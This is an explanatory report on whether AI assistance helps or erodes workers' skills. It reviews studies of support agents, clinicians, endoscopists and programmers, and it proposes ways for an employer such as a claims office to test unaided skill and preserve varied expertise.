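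The researchers think that agents learnt by trying the suggestions and seeing how customers reacted. An agent who never tries an unfamiliar phrase, such as a recap of the problem so far, won't find out that customers like it. The suggestions were also much more specific than the brief weekly coaching agents got before the assistant arrived, in which managers often told them to reduce their handling time without explaining how.

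This evidence is encouraging but weak. The estimates are noisy and cover only chat length, because the researchers did not know which individual chats solved the customer's problem. The estimated time saving was also larger during outages (15% to 25%) than when the assistant was working (10% to 15%). Agents might save a little time by not having suggestions to read, but more likely the outages happened to coincide with easier chats. Easier chats alone wouldn't explain why the saving grew with experience of the assistant, unless agents with more experience also got more of the easier chats.

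No one assigned agents to follow more or fewer suggestions, so those who followed many may have been keener to improve and might have learnt more from any kind of training.

### Fewer warnings in Nairobi

A study of primary care in Kenya had a better comparison group. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) examined 39,849 visits to 15 clinics run by Penda Health in Nairobi. Clinical officers, who train for three years and then intern for one, see most of the patients. Penda randomly gave about half of its officers access to AI Consult, a tool that uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check their notes.

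The officer writes first, and the tool checks each section of the record, such as the diagnosis, once the officer finishes it. A green tick means the tool found no concerns, and a yellow bell means it has advice the officer can open. A red alert interrupts the officer, who must acknowledge it but can leave the decision unchanged. An earlier version gave advice only when officers asked for it, and they used it in about 60% of visits.

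Doctors who did not know which officers had the tool rated the records of 5,666 visits. Officers with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (about 5.5 fewer visits with an error per 100) and 13% fewer treatment errors (about seven fewer per 100). But two doctors rating the same visit agreed only modestly more often than chance about whether it contained an error. OpenAI funded the study, took part in the analysis and selected the doctors.

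To find out whether officers needed fewer warnings over time, Korom and colleagues measured the share of visits in which the first alert in any category was red. For officers who used the tool, this share fell from 45% to 35% over 11 weeks. For the other officers, the tool ran silently and recorded the alerts it would have shown, and their share stayed between 45% and 50%. This makes it unlikely that easier patients or changes to the tool explain the fall. The share also fell for history-taking alone, so the fall was not just the result of early alerts improving later parts of the same visit.

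The officers had clearly learnt to avoid red alerts, but their diagnosis may not have improved as much. For example, missing vital signs trigger a red alert, so an officer can avoid some alerts by remembering to record a patient's temperature and pulse, which is a useful habit but a different skill from recognising an unusual disease. Penda also told officers how their share of unresolved red alerts compared with their colleagues', which gave them a reason to write notes that the tool would not flag. A stricter test of their diagnostic skill would have been to hide the alerts from trained officers on a random sample of visits and have doctors rate their decisions.

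Officers made much better use of the tool after Penda began coaching them. In the first month, they left red alerts unresolved almost as often as officers who could not see them. Penda then appointed experienced users at each clinic to help colleagues, discussed real cases in training sessions and sent officers their individual results. The share of visits with an unresolved red alert fell to 20%, but stayed at about 40% in the comparison group. The reduction in treatment errors grew from 4% in the first month to 13% afterwards. Coaching may not explain all of the improvement, because Penda also made the tool faster during the first month.

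### Better notes without a clear benefit to patients

Researchers then tested an almost identical version of the tool in a second study at Penda, a formal trial with patients' health as the main outcome. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients seen by 103 clinical officers (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, 2026). The results were published on 26 June 2026 (NIHR Birmingham BRC, *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, 2026).

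Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose officer had the tool and 2.0% of the others. The two groups were spread very unevenly across the clinics, and after adjustment for clinic and officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool. The margin of error ranged from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial found no clear evidence of better outcomes. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* reports the 23% figure as a decrease in treatment failures, but the unadjusted rate was slightly higher with the tool. According to Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference because treatment so rarely fails in primary care.

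Expert reviewers again preferred the notes that officers wrote with the tool. They also judged 92% of a sample of 1,000 red alerts to be definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Officers followed the advice completely in 20% of these cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. Penda added no incentives to use the tool in this trial, which may have limited its effect.

Earlier learning may also have narrowed the difference between the groups. The trial began four days after the first study ended, in the same network of clinics, so some officers in the comparison group may already have used the tool for 11 weeks. If they learned anything lasting from it, the trial would underestimate the tool's total effect. Agweyu and colleagues acknowledge that officers in the two groups could share ideas, and that prolonged reliance on the tool could erode skills.

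A study in Nigeria, *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026), gives another reason not to treat better notes as proof of better care. Twenty-one community health workers examined patients and drafted care plans, which they could revise after seeing a language model's feedback. A doctor then independently examined and treated the same patients, and compared the two versions of each plan without knowing which was which.

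The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients and overwhelmingly found the feedback helpful. Academic doctors preferred the revised plans, but they read only the notes and couldn't know about symptoms the workers had missed. The doctors who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement.

The health workers had already formed their own judgement, but they were still not good at judging the advice. The model made 3.75 recommendations per patient, and workers followed about a third of them. They chose recommendations that brought their plan closer to the doctor's only slightly more often than they would have by chance. Abaluck and colleagues had trained them to treat the feedback as potentially flawed and to adopt only what they agreed with, but workers need some medical knowledge to do that well.

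### Programmers who had never used the tool they were learning

Experiments can test learning more directly by taking the help away. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 programmers to complete two short tasks with Trio, a collection of ready-made code that none of them had used before. Over half had been programming for at least seven years. Half could use an AI assistant that could write the complete solution, and everyone could search the web. They had 35 minutes for the tasks and then took a quiz without AI.

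The group with AI scored about four points lower on the 27-point quiz, which the researchers reported as a 17% gap. The largest difference was on questions about finding errors in code, the skill programmers need most when they supervise an AI. The AI group was not significantly faster on average, although everyone in it finished the second task and four of the 26 people without AI did not.

People without AI also ran into more errors, a median of three compared with one for people with AI. Many of those errors involved the ideas the quiz tested, so fixing them taught people how Trio worked. Shen and Tamkin consider this a likely reason for the higher scores.

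The researchers also watched recordings of the sessions and sorted most of the AI group by how they had used the assistant.

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it check and fix their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
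| Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

These groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so better or more curious programmers may have asked better questions. The scores still suggest that having the assistant write code doesn't prevent learning if the programmer then works to understand it. People who retyped the assistant's answer by hand took longer than those who pasted it, but did no better on the quiz.

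The experiment lasted about an hour, and participants had less reason to learn Trio than if their jobs had depended on it. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) covers a longer period, using records from 2018 to 2025 for 10,419 people on a programming practice site. Ordinary users who practised in a style associated with AI improved more slowly, but those linked to elite competitions did not. The study suggests that some people use AI in place of practice while others use it to practise better, and that competitions held without AI select for the second group. In *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026), most of the junior developers interviewed also described learning with AI as shallower than learning through reading, research, and trial and error.

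### Hints, prices and a look in the mirror

*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026) distinguished how often people asked for help from how much work they did before asking. In its experiment, 124 participants solved logic puzzles by using clues to put six objects in the correct order. They first worked alone, then spent 20 minutes on puzzles for which some of them could ask for help, and then worked alone again. Each request revealed the correct position of one object and lowered the participant's score by a small fraction of a point.

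People who spent a larger share of their time working before they asked for help improved more. After the researchers accounted for this and for initial ability, the number of requests made no clear difference. Someone who struggles with a puzzle and then asks for two positions may therefore learn more than someone who asks for one immediately. But participants chose when to ask, so the result doesn't prove that making people wait would help them learn.

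The randomized part of the experiment gives weaker evidence. People with cheap help asked for help on twice as many positions as those with expensive help, and improved less than people with no help, but neither difference was statistically significant. In the final round, all groups were equally accurate, but the cheap-help group took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for the no-help group.

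Wu and colleagues also tried to predict people's final scores from their performance while help was available. The predictions were too high for people who had used help and too low for those who had not. An employer that promotes recruits based on their assisted work could make the same mistake.

Another way to encourage effort is to give hints instead of full answers. In a field experiment by Bastani and colleagues, high-school students who practised maths with unrestricted ChatGPT did better during practice but worse in a later exam than students who had practised without AI. A version limited to hints prevented the drop in exam performance.

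Hints have drawbacks too. According to research reviewed in *Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026), withholding answers can discourage weaker learners and make them more dependent on the system, and people may get the answer from another tool. Such restrictions are hard to enforce. In two of Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies, between a quarter and a third of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. A long series of hints that ends in the answer is not a reliable solution either, because students who clicked through to the end in older tutoring software tended to learn less.

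Maier and colleagues ran an online experiment in which 704 people practised fraction arithmetic and then took a test without AI. Some practised with an assistant that gave only guidance unless they explicitly asked for a complete answer. Between exercises, some of this group saw a summary of how much help they had requested and what this meant for their learning, along with a prompt to think about whether they understood the method.

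This feedback roughly halved the odds that people would ask for a complete answer and raised the odds of success on the test by about half. For example, a person who would have asked for the answer on 50% of exercises would ask on 32%, and a test score of 60% would rise to 69%. The researchers also tried awarding ten points for a correct answer reached alone or with only general guidance, five for one reached with an intermediate result, and one for one reached with the complete answer. They found no evidence that the points changed either outcome. The test immediately followed the practice, so the experiment doesn't show whether the benefit lasts. It also doesn't show whether busy workers would keep reading the messages.

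### What separates learning from copying

The support agents who followed the most suggestions seemed to learn the most, but the programmers who left the most work to AI learnt the least. The two groups relied on AI differently. Agents chose among short suggestions, saw the customer's reaction within minutes and handled similar problems for months. The assistant also made no suggestions in 30% to 40% of chats, so agents kept practising without it. Programmers who delegated everything received a finished solution to a task they would never repeat, and encountered few errors that might have made them think about it.

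This contrast suggests several ways to help workers learn, but nobody in these workplace studies varied them one at a time.

| Design choice | Evidence from work | Evidence from experiments on learners |
|---|---|---|
| First attempt before advice | Part of the Kenyan and Nigerian tools, but not tested separately | People who worked longer before asking for help improved more, but they chose when to ask |
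| Visible results | Support agents saw customers' reactions, and those who tried more suggestions seemed to learn more | Programmers without AI met more errors and scored higher |
| Reasons for the advice | Part of AI Consult, but not tested separately | Programmers who asked for explanations scored higher, in tiny groups that were not random |
| Hints before answers | None in these studies | Prevented a loss of learning among school students |
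| Feedback on reliance | Part of Penda's coaching, which encouraged officers to act on advice | Reduced requests for answers and raised test scores in a randomised experiment |

The last row covers two opposite aims. Penda wanted officers to stop ignoring good warnings, while Maier and colleagues wanted learners to stop asking for answers. An employer should decide which problem it has before showing workers their figures. It could tell a handler, "You opened the file before accepting 12 of your last 40 suggestions." That would encourage the handler to check files without setting a target for adherence. Like adherence rates, these figures should not affect pay or promotion.

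The claims office could turn its recommendations into hints for recruits. Instead of "investigate", the screen would first show "The policy is three weeks old. Did the customer have an earlier one?" The recruit would check, enter a decision and then see the full recommendation with its reasons. Wu and colleagues cite research on chess in which the effect of AI help depended on whether it told players what to do or directed their attention. The hint directs the recruit's attention, and the recruit also learns a question to ask about the next claim. Anyone who is stuck should be able to open the recommendation straight away, and doctors should never have to work through hints when a patient is in danger.

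Results are harder to provide. If investigators check 50 random claims a week in an office with ten handlers, each handler gets about five results a week. A handler who is right 91% of the time would hear about a mistake about once a fortnight, perhaps long after forgetting the claim.

Settled claims can teach recruits much faster. A recruit who spends five minutes on each could work through 20 in an afternoon, deciding each one before seeing the recommendation and the investigators' answer. The session would cost £33 of the recruit's time. If the office included ten claims that the recommender got wrong, the recruit would see as many of its errors as in 100 ordinary claims. The office should tell recruits that it has included an unusual number of errors, or they may conclude that the advice is right only half the time.

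Recruits also need time with experienced colleagues. In 12 of the 13 accounts in *Verification-Conditioned Use*, junior developers no longer asked senior ones how to implement something or which library to use, because they had already got the answer from AI. They still asked about business rules, project conventions and the overall design of the software. An employer can reserve an hour a week for recruits and experienced colleagues to discuss decisions that depend on such knowledge, which the system may lack.

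All this reduces output in the short term. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that agents in their first month resolved 0.7 more issues per hour with the assistant. If a company hid the assistant's suggestions in one chat in five so that recruits could practise, and the benefit fell in proportion, each recruit would resolve about 0.14 fewer issues per hour. That may not be worthwhile in a contact centre, where, by industry estimates, 60% of agents leave each year. It makes more sense in a hospital or an insurer that expects its recruits to supervise the system for a decade.

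An employer can test hints by randomly assigning half of its recruits to receive them and giving the rest ordinary recommendations. After two months, all the recruits would decide the same 100 settled claims without help. With ten recruits in each group, and skill that typically differs by five percentage points between recruits, the measured difference in accuracy between the groups would have a margin of error of five to six points either way. An office with only a handful of recruits would do better to pool its results with other branches.

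## Testing whether workers lose skills or come to depend on the system

The office needs to know whether an experienced claims handler can still judge claims well without the recommender. The handler's accuracy with the system switched on cannot show this, because assisted work can overstate unaided skill, as it did in the puzzle experiment by Wu and colleagues.

Deskilling and dependence need different tests, because a worker can become dependent without losing any skills. *Resume-ing Control* (2026), an interview study of recruiters, found that some junior staff feared they could no longer do parts of their job without AI. That fear alone could make a recruiter dependent, even if the recruiter still had the skills.

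### How a skill fades

Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) is the classic account of how automation erodes workers' skills. It describes industrial plant operators who are left to watch an automated process and take over when it goes wrong. Their skills deteriorate without use, but they usually have to take over in abnormal conditions, which require more skill than routine work did.

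Workers who follow a recommender also get less feedback on their own judgement. A handler who decides alone can later check their reasoning against the outcome, but one who accepts the advice learns only whether the advice was sound.

The system may also change where people look. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less across the screen when software was marking possible growths. In a published response to the paper, Levartovsky and Kopylov suggest that such doctors are waiting for the software's marks instead of searching systematically. The experiment measured doctors while the software was running, so it can't show whether they search systematically again when it is off.

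Evidence from aviation suggests that some skills last better than others. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) summarises work by Casner and colleagues (2014), who found that airline pilots' hand-flying skills were largely intact, but that the pilots had become worse at keeping track of the situation, diagnosing failures and deciding what to do next. Budzyń and colleagues cite other research in which heavy automation did weaken manual flying. The studies disagree about manual flying, but a workplace recommender mostly takes over thinking. A claims office should therefore worry more about whether handlers still know what to ask than about whether they remember how to fill in the forms.

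### Nineteen doctors in Poland

The most carefully argued evidence comes from colonoscopy. A doctor passes a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Software draws a box around anything that resembles one, and the doctor decides what to do. The usual measure of a doctor's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of procedures in which they find at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

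Four Polish clinics introduced such software in late 2021 as part of a trial that switched it on or off according to the date. Budzyń and colleagues compared procedures done without AI in the three months before the software arrived with procedures done on "off" days in the three months after. They left out the first 100 procedures each clinic did after introducing it. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 28 years of experience on average.

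Adenoma detection fell from 28.4% of 795 procedures to 22.4% of 648, a drop of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). It fell at all four clinics, and only four doctors improved. After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 0.69 times what they had been.

The study had no comparison group of clinics without AI, so anything else that changed that winter could have caused the drop. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which left the clinics free to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of procedures in the study, including those done with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), points out that busier doctors may be more tired or have less time for each patient. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence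 in Colonoscopy*, notes that the researchers did not know how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects detection.

The patients in the second period may also have had fewer adenomas to find. Doctors using AI in that period detected adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than the same doctors had achieved without AI a few months earlier. A randomised trial of the same device found that it raised detection by about a fifth. If it had the same effect in Poland, 25.3% with AI would correspond to about 21% without it, close to the 22.4% observed. These figures are consistent with the second group of patients being healthier and the doctors' skills being unchanged, but they don't prove it, because doctors who had stopped searching carefully would also do worse both with and without AI. Budzyń and colleagues also suspect that trials like that one exaggerate the benefit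 of AI, because using it on other days may have weakened the skills of doctors in the control groups.

Another objection is that doctors found as many advanced adenomas, the more serious growths, per procedure as before (0.063 compared with 0.062). Margondai and colleagues think this is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. But the evidence is weaker than it looks, because advanced adenomas are rare and the margin of error would allow for a fall of nearly half.

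Osmani doubts that doctors with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests that they may have changed their habits instead. That seems the most likely explanation if AI caused the decline at all. The distinction makes no difference to patients, but it matters to employers because a habit is probably easier to restore than a skill.

### Three years in Japan

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed a single Japanese centre from 2021 to 2023. Half of its rooms had the detection software, and the study compared 2,356 procedures with the software to 2,356 without it, matched on patient characteristics. A running total for each group of doctors showed whether detection was getting better or worse.

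Detection did not decline in the rooms without AI. Doctors who had started with a detection rate of at least 25% improved there, and the others showed no significant change. But doctors may improve over three years through ordinary practice, which could have hidden a modest loss caused by the software. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* welcomes the results but acknowledges that the study had no beginners and that its team included developers of the system. It also says the Polish decline was greatest among less experienced doctors, which cannot be right because all 19 were experienced.

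A later letter, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), pointed out that, in the same data, doctors found more than twice as many invasive cancers, and more large adenomas, in the rooms without AI. The letter suggests that the software distracts doctors with trivial growths. Differences between the patients could also explain the result, because they were matched rather than randomised. Either way, the result concerns how doctors work with AI, not whether they lose skill. It shows why an employer should count serious misses separately. A claims office could report a rising detection rate while losing money if its handlers caught more padded invoices but fewer staged accidents.

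### Before, during and after in Norway

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) used the design best suited to the question. Thirteen doctors at three Norwegian clinics did 5,013 procedures, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted the procedures in which the doctor found at least one polyp that looked 5 mm or larger.

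| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% of 678 | 39.5% of 651 | 36.3% of 476 |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% of 1,075 | 26.7% of 1,088 | 27.2% of 1,045 |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it, and made no significant difference to the others. Neither group performed significantly differently after AI than before it. Once the researchers accounted for who did each procedure, the less experienced doctors' odds of finding a polyp after AI were 1.03 times their original odds. Without that adjustment, they appeared to have kept more than half of their gain, mostly because the doctors who did the most procedures in the last phase were mainly the ones with high rates to begin with. Some of the others did very few (one did only 14).

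Pedersen and colleagues report neither a loss nor a lasting gain. How much this rules out depends on the study's size. They calculated that they needed 688 procedures per phase in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a change from 30% to 35%. The standard formula gives 1,376, exactly twice as many, and neither group reached 1,376 in any phase. By the same formula, the chance of detecting a five-point change between the first and last phases was about 69% for the experienced doctors and 43% for the others.

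The confidence intervals are more informative. For experienced doctors in the Norwegian study, the unadjusted odds ratio between the first and last phases was 0.93 (interval 0.76 to 1.12). From a starting rate of 28.3%, that is consistent with anything from a fall to 23.1% to a rise to 30.7%. The equivalent Polish ratio was 0.70 (interval 0.55 to 0.90). The Norwegian result makes a loss as large as the Polish estimate unlikely for these doctors, but a true ratio of 0.85 would be consistent with both studies. The difference between the two estimates could also be due to chance (p is about 0.08). For the less experienced doctors, the interval runs from a fall of five percentage points to a rise of nearly seven.

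The studies also measured different things. The Polish figure includes tiny adenomas, which the Norwegian one leaves out, so if doctors stopped noticing only the smallest growths, only the Polish figure would get worse. The Polish doctors were also alternating between days with AI and days without it, while the Norwegians had given it up. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade once the software is gone. The experienced Norwegians are also a weak test of dependence. The software did not improve their results and some found its sound disturbing, so they were unlikely to come to rely on it.

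On this evidence, a large and lasting loss of skill among experienced doctors looks unlikely, but a smaller or temporary one remains quite possible. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews the Polish study but not the other two, and treats the Polish result as a signal to investigate rather than an established effect. That is about right even with the other two studies included. Public worry exceeds what the data support. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) reports a survey in which 77% of US physicians and 70% of nurses feared losing skills through over-reliance on AI.

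### Giving up when the help stops

Dependence can appear much faster than deskilling. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) ran three randomised experiments in which some people solved problems with a chatbot based on GPT-5 and others worked alone. After about ten minutes, the researchers removed the chatbot without warning and gave everyone three more problems. Participants could skip any problem without penalty.

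| Task | Solved: after AI / never had AI | Skipped: after AI / never had AI |
|---|---|---|
| Fractions, 305 people | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% |
| Fractions again, 585 people | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% |
| Reading, 168 people | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, and weak participants could meet that threshold by copying the chatbot's answers. The second experiment used a test taken before anyone had help, and the gap in problems solved shrank from 17 points to six. The difference in skipping was no longer significant.

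Skipping is a useful measure because it separates people who are unwilling to try a problem from those who try and fail because they lack the skill. Liu and colleagues suggest that quick answers change people's sense of how long a task should take, so that ordinary effort starts to feel excessive. In the second experiment, the 61% of chatbot users who mainly asked for answers later solved 65% of the problems, compared with 76% for those who asked for hints. Users chose how to use the chatbot, so the difference may reflect the kinds of people in each group.

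These tasks were short and low-stakes, and the researchers tested people immediately, so nobody knows whether the effect would last until the next day. Handlers also can't skip a claim, so reluctance at work would more likely appear as a less careful reading of the file, a referral to a colleague or a decision to wait until the system is back.

For *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026), Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues spent a year with 42 cancer specialists and administrators at a North American hospital group whose staff had begun planning radiation treatment with AI. Planning became 15% faster. Within months, staff who used to draw up three or four candidate plans by hand sometimes stopped at one or two, and a senior doctor said, "My intuition is rusting." By the ninth month, at least three planners said they had become slower at manual work. When the researchers asked a couple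 of staff to make a plan without AI, they took longer than they once had.

This is good evidence of how the staff felt but weak evidence of how much skill they had lost, because the exercise was informal and the researchers had no timed plans from before the system arrived. One planner also said she would struggle to keep up with her caseload without the system, which points to another kind of dependence. An employer can come to depend on a system in this way even if its workers lose no skill. If each plan takes 15% less time and the hospital fills the saved time with more patients, going back to manual planning would require 18% more hours.

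A few staff had found their own remedies. One made at least one plan a week without AI. Another ran a weekly bet in which colleagues guessed the system's plan before seeing it, and the closest guess won a coffee. The bet is clever because it makes people think through the case and takes almost no time, but it trains them to predict the system rather than to notice when it is wrong.

### Which skills can lapse

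Not every skill is worth preserving. In *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026), the surgeon Nabil Chehade says he used to worry that colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open the abdomen when something went wrong. Fifteen or 20 years later, he says, they can deal with many of those complications without opening it. Margondai and colleagues cite two reviews, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, in which calculators improved pupils' mathematical skills.

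Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter with the same title as the Polish study, call this skill reallocation. A doctor who no longer has to scan every frame for polyps may focus instead on exposing hidden parts of the bowel or deciding which growths matter. They argue that reallocation becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills people need when the software is missing, impaired or misleading.

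That condition is harder to meet than it sounds. Surgeons could let their open surgery skills lapse because they had gained another way to handle the emergency. Pupils can rely on a calculator because it is almost never wrong, and a pupil with a rough sense of the answer will notice a typing mistake. But when a recommender gives wrong advice on one claim in ten, a handler who can't judge claims can't tell which one it got wrong.

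The claims office can roughly estimate whether practice without the system's advice is worth the cost. Suppose ten handlers each judge 20 settled claims a month without advice, at five minutes a claim. At £20 an hour, this costs £4,000 a year. Suppose also that without this practice, the share of wrong suggestions they catch would fall from 45% to 35%. If the system makes 100 wrong suggestions a week, handlers would miss ten more of them each week. At £300 per mistake, that would cost £156,000 a year. The practice would therefore be worth its cost even if it prevented only a small part of the decline.

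The case for a fallback is weaker in this office. If handlers' unaided accuracy had dropped from 93% to 85%, a week without the system would produce 80 extra mistakes, costing £24,000. On those grounds alone, practice would pay for itself only if week-long breakdowns happened more often than once every six years, and many claims could wait for the repair. A hospital should give the fallback much more weight, because treatment can't be paused in the middle of a procedure.

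On the same assumptions, practice would no longer be worthwhile as an aid to checking once fewer than about 2.6 suggestions in 1,000 were wrong. An employer could then reasonably let a skill lapse if it also had another fallback, but it should decide this openly for each skill. Handlers could stop practising depreciation calculations by hand now, because software does them reliably and anyone can relearn the method in an afternoon. Recognising an inflated repair bill takes years to learn, and handlers need that skill when the system misses one.

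### A test of unaided skill

The office should measure how well workers perform unaided before it switches the system on, because nobody can reconstruct that baseline later. *Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy* (Mori, Kopylov and colleagues), a European medical society's position statement, recommends monitoring detection rates before, during and after AI is introduced. This recommendation is based on expert opinion because the society found no relevant prospective studies. Van de Sande and colleagues add that hospitals should audit performance with and without AI separately, and schedule periods of work or simulation with the software off.

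The simplest test for the claims office uses settled claims for which investigators already know the right answer. Each handler gets a different random selection and decides every claim without advice. The table shows how many claims the office needs in each round to have an 80% chance of detecting a given fall in accuracy, if handlers start at 93%.

| Fall in unaided accuracy | Claims per round | Time for each of ten handlers |
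|---|---|---|
| From 93% to 83% | 165 | 1.4 hours |
| From 93% to 88% | 540 | 4.5 hours |
| From 93% to 90% | 1,360 | 11.3 hours |

The middle row is a sensible choice for a test every six months and costs £900 a round. The test can't show which handlers have declined, because with 54 claims each, an individual's score has a margin of error of about seven points. The office should therefore not use it to judge anyone's performance. An unusually good first result would make every later one look like a fall, so it makes sense to run the test twice before launch and average the scores. Handlers who joined after the launch belong in a separate group, since they may never have had the skill.

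Average accuracy can also hide the loss that matters most, which is the ability to spot the recommender's errors. Most claims are easy, and a handler who has lost that ability might still get them right. The office should therefore add a second set made up of claims on which the advice was wrong. If handlers working alone would get 60% of these right, about 175 claims per round are enough to detect a fall to 45%.

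A scheduled test measures what handlers can do when they are trying. To measure what they do in routine work, the office can use the 50 random claims a week on which handlers already decide before they see the advice. These decisions are not quite unaided, because the handler knows that advice is coming. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which people reading mammograms detected less when they expected computer support. For half of the 50 claims, the office could tell the handler that no advice will follow. After 12 weeks it would have 300 verified decisions of each kind, and could estimate the effect of expecting advice to within about four points.

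To test for dependence, the office should record how long handlers take on claims without advice and how often they refer those claims to a colleague or postpone them. A handler who is accurate but takes twice as long, or who refers or postpones every difficult case, has become dependent, but an accuracy score would not show it.

A hospital would need about 820 unaided procedures in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in adenoma detection from 28% to 22%, more than the Polish study had in either. Withholding AI may also harm patients. In Norway, the less experienced doctors found polyps in about eight more patients per 100 when they had it. Testing such doctors on recorded procedures is safer, but it shows only whether they notice a growth on the screen, not how well they move the camera. Unaided sessions with real patients are easier to justify for experienced doctors where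 AI has made no measurable difference to their results.

### When to act on the result

The office should decide how it will respond to each possible score before it sees any results, or managers will be tempted to explain away a bad score. With 540 claims per round, a fall of up to three percentage points could easily be due to chance. The following thresholds are a starting point for an office whose score must not drop below 88%.

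| Result compared with the baseline | Response |
|---|---|
| Fall of less than 3 points | Carry on |
| Fall of 3 to 5 points | Repeat the test within a month on fresh claims |
| Fall of more than 5 points, or a second fall of more than 3 | Start regular unaided practice and retest after three months |
| Unaided accuracy below 85% | Stop counting on handlers as the fallback, and arrange another |

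If handlers do well on the scheduled test but badly on live claims, they still have the skill but are not using it, so more practice would probably not help. They need more time to check suggestions, fewer suggestions to approve or a stronger reason to check them. If they do badly on both, the office should find out which types of claim they have become worse at handling and build the practice around those.

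No study has established how much practice is enough. One plan a week was one specialist's rule, and the hospital never tested it. The office can test this by giving half of its handlers 20 unaided claims a month and the other half none, then comparing the two groups' scores at the next round. A small office should pool its results with other branches, as in the trial of hints for recruits.

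## Keeping expert knowledge and varied practice in the system

The claims office could lose knowledge as its handlers came to work in the same way, even if each of them could still pass a test of unaided skill. Suppose ten handlers assess water-damage claims. Three judge by the photographs and are right 85% of the time, six phone the repair firm and are right 90%, and one compares each claim with local weather records and is right 95%. A recommender that learns from all of them suggests phoning the repair firm, because most of its good examples come from handlers who did that.

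The first three handlers become more accurate. The other six save time because the system drafts their questions, and the expert follows its suggestion because a phone call is quicker than searching weather records. The office's accuracy rises from 89% to 90%, and each handler is better off in some way. But the office could have reached 95%, and its next set of training data will include no examples of handlers checking weather records.

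### Members who learn from a shared code

March (1991), in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*, used a computer model to study how organisations lose good ideas in this way. The modelled organisation has 50 members, each with their own beliefs, and a shared *code* of rules, procedures and accepted beliefs. Reality is represented by 30 yes-or-no questions with fixed answers. Members start with a random "yes", "no" or "no opinion" on each question, and the code starts with no opinions.

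In each period, members and the code learn from each other. If the code has an answer to a question and it differs from a member's, the member adopts the code's answer with probability p₁. The code learns only from members who are right on more questions than it is. If k more of these members disagree with it on a question than agree with it, the code's answer changes with probability 1 − (1 − p₂)ᵏ. In the claims office, the recommender would be the code, p₁ would be how readily handlers adopt its answers, and p₂ would be how readily retraining picks up what the better handlers know.

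When membership is fixed and reality doesn't change, the code and the members always end up with the same beliefs, though not necessarily the right ones. The results are by far the best when the code learns quickly and members learn slowly. Members gain at first by copying the code, which is closer to reality than the average member. But the code can improve only by learning from people whose beliefs differ from it, and fast learners soon adopt the code's beliefs.

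In a small example, there are five questions, and the right answer to each is yes. The system is right on the first three, and a handler, Ana, is right on the first four. Both are wrong on the fifth. With p₂ at 0.5, the system has an even chance in each period of learning Ana's answer to the fourth question, provided that she hasn't already abandoned it.

| | Ana learns slowly (p₁ = 0.1) | Ana learns fast (p₁ = 0.9) |
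|---|---|---|
| System learns the answer in the first period | 50% | 50% |
| System doesn't learn it, and Ana gives it up | 5% | 45% |
| Neither changes | 45% | 5% |
| Right answer survives in the end | 91% | 53% |

If neither changes, the next period has the same odds. The answer therefore survives with probability 0.5/(0.5 + 0.05), or 91%, when Ana learns slowly, and 0.5/(0.5 + 0.45), or 53%, when she learns fast. (If both change at once, Ana later relearns the answer from the system.) When the answer is lost, Ana and the system agree on everything, including two mistakes, so neither can learn more from the other.

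March also found that a group with a mix of fast and slow learners does better than one in which everyone learns at the mix's average speed. Before everyone converges on the same beliefs, the slow learners contribute most of the new knowledge but the fast learners get most of the benefit, so individuals have no obvious reason to choose to learn slowly.

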